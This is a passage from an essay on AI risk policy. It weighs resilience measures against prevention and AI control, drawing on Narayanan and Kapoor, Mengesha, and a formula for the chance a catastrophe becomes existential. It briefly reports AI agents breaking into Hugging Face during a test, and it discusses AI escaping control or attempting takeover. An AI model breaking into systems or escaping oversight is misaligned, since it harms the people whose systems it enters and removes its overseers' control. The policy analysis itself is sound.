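Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing emails to explain why the main defences should lie outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive message has no information about whether the customer will use it for marketing or to steal passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect against the theft whether a person or a model wrote the message. These defences would also hinder a misaligned AI that tried to break in.

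Some writers call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the matter. But a speculative risk can still be large. If there is an 80% chance that the danger is zero and a 20% chance that it is 50%, people who have to decide today face a 10% risk. The chance of settling the question is also a reason to fund the research early.

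They also expect organisations to catch dangerous systems before trusting them with anything important. If a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, the organisation would soon send it back to its designers. Companies adopt most technology this way. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a system can do real damage before anyone has approved it for important work.

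*AI as Normal Technology* sorts resilience measures into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be like: protecting institutions such as the free press, building expertise in government and among researchers, and setting up direct defences such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections. The fourth includes releasing models openly and encouraging competition, which spread power more widely but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

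They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it has already spread, and that a world relying on one or two models would share their weaknesses, just as the many machines running Windows in the 2000s shared flaws that let computer worms spread. They also expect AI to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The evidence for this is mixed, since software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates but attacks that use AI have still increased.

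The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that today's judgements about what AI can't do won't apply to the resulting systems. If so, institutions would not have decades to adapt, and defences built against human hackers might soon stop working.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this possibility more seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to measure its progress towards automating AI research. So far they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They still think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. They treat alignment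 as one defence among many and describe resilience as the most neglected.

Mengesha observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and include little about coordinating a response when prevention fails. A good explanation for this neglect is that a company would pay for shared preparations itself, while the benefits would go to everyone. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, for example by agreeing in advance who will do what in an emergency. If this incentive problem, and not a lack of useful projects, explains the underinvestment, additional funding may achieve more here than in better-funded work.

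### When there is no chance to recover

The main objection to resilience is that some harms leave nobody able to recover. Backup power stations are no use after extinction, and a permanent dictatorship would control the courts, the press and the power stations too. Sienicki and Sienicki define a quantity, *Q*, that helps to separate these cases. It is the chance that a catastrophe, once it has happened, does not end in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. If all such endings begin with a catastrophe, their probability is:

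P(existential catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% and *Q*, the chance that a catastrophe does not become existential, is 90%. The existential risk is then 0.5%. Prevention that halves the chance of a catastrophe cuts the existential risk to 0.25%, and so does resilience that raises *Q* to 95%. But if nothing can raise *Q* above zero for a particular danger, such as a hostile superintelligence, prevention is the only way to reduce the existential risk from it.

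A change in *Q* can also mislead. In the same example, 4.5 of the five percentage points are catastrophes that people would recover from. If a new safeguard removes four of those points and cuts the existential risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, *Q* falls from 90% to about 56%, since most of what the safeguard prevented was recoverable. The safeguard is still an improvement because it lowers the existential risk.

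*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that resilience can help even against AI that escapes control. Better computer security could make recovery possible, though very costly. Reserves of food and medicine, and duplicate power infrastructure, would let a government take drastic steps to contain the AI with less harm to its citizens. An AI considering a takeover would also be less sure of success, which might deter it. These measures are easier to agree on than a halt to AI development.

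This argument is persuasive if the machine is about as capable as the people trying to stop it, or if they catch it early, but much less so if the machine understands the defences better than their designers do. Resilience may still give people more time, but they would have to use it to regain control, which brings back the problem that the first strategy tries to solve.

### Facts and values

More evidence could settle part of the dispute over priorities. One important question is whether AI can soon do AI research by itself. If it can, a fast takeoff could leave institutions less time to adapt, which would strengthen the case for working on control first. Other questions are whether a given safeguard works and whether people could recover if it failed. The two sides could in principle agree on a test for each.

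Even people who accepted the same forecasts could disagree about which risks should come first. Suppose a vaccine programme lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 99% of people by 0.2 percentage points, and research on controlling AI lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 points. Among people alive today, the vaccines would save about 15.8 million lives in expectation and the research about 8 million. But if survivors of the pandemic could rebuild, someone who cares about future generations may think extinction is far more than twice as bad, and would choose the research.

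People also disagree about what makes a future bad. Those who value self-government for its own sake will rank a permanent concentration of power closer to extinction than those who care mainly about welfare will. The claim that a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover depends on both a forecast of how each ruler would behave and a judgement about what people would lose.

Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience partly for moral reasons. Since they demand a public justification for restrictions, they would accept public spending on defences more readily than a rule requiring a licence to build AI, even if both saved the same number of lives. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, likewise proposes resilience as an alternative to restrictions on what companies may release. People who think the state's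 first duty is to keep its citizens alive will find the moral argument for resilience less convincing.

Many measures don't require settling these differences, since all three strategies can use audits, secure computers and officials who understand AI. Their supporters would still disagree about whether to release the most capable models openly, a step nobody can reverse. An unsure government could delay open release while it learns more, but each year of delay gives the companies that hold the models more time to entrench themselves.
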